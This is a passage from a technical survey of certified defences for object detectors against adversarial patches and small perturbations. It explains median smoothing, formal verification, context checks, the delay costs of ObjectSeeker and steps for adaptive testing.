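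Xiang and colleagues also tried two patches of 0.5% each and reported 51.7%, 24.6% and 5.1% for the three distances. These figures are estimates rather than certificates because the team checked only one in 2,500 pairs of positions on 200 images.

### Median smoothing

In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) certify boxes against small changes spread over the whole image, rather than against patches, which can change a few pixels by any amount. They add different random noise to 2,000 copies of an image, remove most of the noise with a separate network, run the detector on every copy and take the median of each box coordinate.

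The median works better than the mean because a few bad copies hardly affect it. If the left edge of a box is at 100 pixels in 90% of the copies and at 400 in the rest, the mean is 130 and the median is 100.

The guarantee depends on the noise's standard deviation σ and on the L2 norm of the perturbation, which must stay below a limit ε. The median of the attacked image then lies between two percentiles of the clean image's noisy results:

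$$\underline{p} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) \qquad \overline{p} = \Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value, measured in standard deviations from the mean. If the perturbation is half the noise's standard deviation, these are the 30.85th and 69.15th percentiles. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, a ratio of 1.44, which widens the range to the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles.

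The table uses invented values for the left edge of box A, with a clean median of 100 pixels. The last column assumes that all four edges can move inwards and outwards by the same amounts and that the object fills the original box.

| ε/σ | Percentiles | Range of the left edge (pixels) | Lowest possible IoU with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.85th to 69.15th | 98–103 | 0.88 |
| 1.44 | 7.5th to 92.5th | 88–118 | 0.41 |

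At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, the box is certified in the first row but not in the second. The certificate is statistical, because 2,000 copies give only an estimate of each percentile. To be 99.999% confident of an upper bound, Chiang and colleagues take a higher value than the estimate. For the 69.15th percentile, they use roughly the 1,470th of the 2,000 sorted values instead of the 1,383rd.

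#### Matching boxes across copies

The calculation works only if the same box is in the same place on every list. The number and order of the boxes a detector returns can vary, so Chiang and colleagues first group the boxes by class and by position in a 3 by 3 grid over the image. Within each group, they sort the boxes by the position of their centres, then fill the unused places with infinity.

Suppose a group contains only A and D, in that order. In a copy where the detector misses A, D moves up to first place, and the left edge in that place jumps from 100 to 400 pixels. The upper bound becomes 400 only when more than about 31% of copies miss A at a ratio of 0.5, or 7.5% at a ratio of 1.44. If A and D belong to different classes or to different parts of the grid, they are in separate groups, so D can't take A's place. When A is missing, its place is instead filled with infinity, so the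 certificate still fails if too many copies miss A.

Grouping and denoising made a large difference on COCO with YOLOv3. Certified average precision is the guaranteed minimum average precision under any attack within the limit.

| Version | Average precision, clean | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 alone | 48.66% | none |
| Smoothing, no groups | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Smoothing, groups, no denoising | 9.49% | 0.44% |
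| Smoothing, groups and denoising | 32.04% | 4.18% |

The best version loses a third of its clean accuracy, and its certificate covers only tiny changes, up to an L2 norm of 0.36. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a 416-by-416-pixel image shifts each value by about an eighth of one level on a 256-level scale. Changing every value by eight levels gives a norm about 63 times as large. Changing one colour value of a single pixel from 0 to 1 also exceeds the limit, so the certificate does not cover even a one-pixel patch that does this.

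### Formal verification

None of the three certificates involves analysing the detector itself. Formal verification instead analyses the network's calculations to prove a property of every input within a limit. A common technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates the range of every later value, up to the box coordinates.

In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) turned such coordinate ranges into bounds on IoU. Suppose A's left edge can be anywhere from 88 to 118 pixels and its other edges are fixed. The minimum IoU with the object is then 0.82. Dividing the smallest possible intersection (8,200 square pixels) by the largest possible union (11,200) gives a looser bound of 0.73, because no single position of the edge produces both values. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and on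 runways seen from a landing aircraft, and found it more accurate than a simpler version.

NMS is harder to verify because its result depends on the order of the scores. If box A's score can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.95 and box B's from 0.65 to 0.90, either box could rank first, and a verifier has to cover both orders and the deletions that follow from each. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of boxes. ObjectSeeker and median smoothing avoid this problem because they treat the whole detector, including NMS, as a single function and use its output.

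A verifier can also stop just before NMS. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a simplified YOLOv2 as a benchmark. The task is to prove that at least one box still detects the correct object with a score above the threshold after any perturbation within a limit. This is the exact opposite of the condition for hiding an object. Since NMS alone can't hide an object, the proof ensures that some box remains near the object, though it may be badly placed. It doesn't rule out duplicates or phantom boxes.

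The benchmark also shows how far the field is from verifying a deployed detector. Its images are 52 pixels wide, with about 150 times fewer pixels than a 640-pixel image, and its backbone is much smaller than the original's. *LipSSD* (2026) concludes that formal verification does not yet work for large detectors and datasets, and that median smoothing is hard to use where delay is critical. Its method limits how strongly parts of the network can react to a change in their input, to improve robustness against known attacks, but it doesn't claim a certificate. The recent work has therefore given verifiers a shared test problem but has not replaced the certified results from 2020 to 2022.

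### Context-consistency checks

A simpler method is to check whether a detection fits its surroundings. A system might flag a car in the sky, or a pedestrian who vanishes from one video frame and returns in the next. Such checks need little computation and can expose crude phantom boxes, but they may also flag real objects that are unusual, and miss phantoms that an attacker puts in plausible places, such as a pedestrian on the pavement.

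Context can also help an attacker. Xiang and Mittal report that Saha and colleagues had earlier found that YOLOv2's use of distant parts of the image made it vulnerable to patches that didn't touch the object. Saha and colleagues trained the detector to rely less on context. They did not prove that this defence is robust, and they tested it only against a patch placed in the corner of the image and not adapted to the defence.

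### What the certificates cover

| | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker | Median smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed attack | one patch, about 0.6% of the image | one patch, 1% of the image | L2 norm below 0.36, any pixels |
| Guarantee for a certified object | an overlapping box of any class, or an alarm | an overlapping box of the correct class | a box of the correct class with an IoU above 0.5 |
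| False boxes | no guarantee | no guarantee | certified precision limits their number |
| Delay | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Work per image | one detector run and a second network | 121 detector runs | 2,000 detector runs |

The first two certificates hold for any pixels inside the patch, however the detector responds to them. They therefore also cover a backdoor that hides objects, provided that the trigger fits inside the assumed patch, which an umbrella used as a trigger usually wouldn't.

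False boxes can weaken both patch defences. ObjectSeeker adds the boxes from its copies to the output, so a false box that a patch creates in any one copy can appear in the result. In DetectorGuard, a false box over a hidden object erases the marks that would have caused an alarm. The guarantee still holds because some box overlaps the object, but that box may have the wrong class and size. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking each box with a separate image classifier, which they say should work in practice but do not prove.

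An attacker could also try to cause alarms. DetectorGuard sets negative scores to zero but puts no upper limit on positive ones, so a patch could presumably produce high scores for an object that isn't there.

#### Delay from the extra runs

Xiang and colleagues reduced ObjectSeeker's running time by using 10 lines in each direction instead of 30. With 1,280-pixel images, it then took 771 ms on one GPU and 117 ms on eight. Halving the image size cut the time further to 40 ms, while certified recall for distant patches on VOC fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%. The defence was still too slow for a 33 ms deadline. Xiang and colleagues suggest using it on recorded video or on only some of the frames.

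None of these times include an attack meant to slow the defence itself. A small patch stays at least partly visible in the original image and in at least 60 of the 120 copies, so it could flood NMS 61 times. The strongest whole-image attack in the tests by Xia and colleagues added 26 ms. If each flood added that much, 61 runs in sequence would add 1.6 seconds.

The pruning step could also become slow. If each of the 60 flooded copies returned 300 boxes, the step would receive 18,000 boxes, and comparing them all would involve about 162 million pairs. ObjectSeeker ignores boxes from the copies if their confidence scores fall below a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the detector and dataset, but some attacks push scores close to 1. Filtering against the boxes from the original image would remove some of the flood, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

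The proof still holds if each detector run caps its number of boxes and the certification uses the same cap, because an attacker can't influence a run in which the patch is blanked out. Capping the combined boxes from all copies breaks the proof, since phantom boxes could displace the one box it relies on. A time limit that returns empty results for unfinished copies also breaks the proof.

### Testing a certified defence

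A certificate applies to one labelled object in one test image. The calculation needs the object's true box, so it can't run on a live camera, and an operator can't tell whether the pedestrian ahead belongs to the certified 15%. Certified recall measured on public photographs may also be higher or lower than it would be where the detector is deployed.

Surviving known attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed detector with DAG, Xie and colleagues' attack on region proposals, and recall fell by only 1.1%. They conclude that the detector is probably far more robust than the certificate shows. That may be true, but the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a better attack might have lowered recall further.

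An adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it, has to cover the attacks outside the certificate as well as those inside it:

1. **Certify on local footage.** Use labelled images from the place of deployment, the installed settings and the largest patch that an attacker could realistically use. Report the result for patches on the object separately.
2. **Attack the whole defence.** Optimise against its final output, including the second network or all the copies. For a defence with random noise, increase the number of copies per gradient until the result stops changing.
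3. **Attack certified objects too.** If a patch within the assumed limit hides even one of them, there is an error in the code or in the certification. With median smoothing, allow for the small statistical failure rate.
4. **Exceed the assumptions.** Try two patches, larger patches and, for the patch defences, faint changes across the whole image.
5. **Change the attacker's aim.** Try to create phantom boxes, to replace accurate boxes with very large ones, to cause false alarms and to prolong processing.
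6. **Measure everything in the same run.** Record recall, false boxes, alarms and total time for clean and attacked images, with the same random-noise controls as before.

Steps 2 and 3 should also use objects that the detector finds but can't certify. With YOLOR on COCO, clean recall was 60% and certified recall for patches on the object was 15.5%. If both use the same criterion for a found object, recall under the strongest possible attack lies between these two figures, and a good adaptive attack lowers the upper bound.
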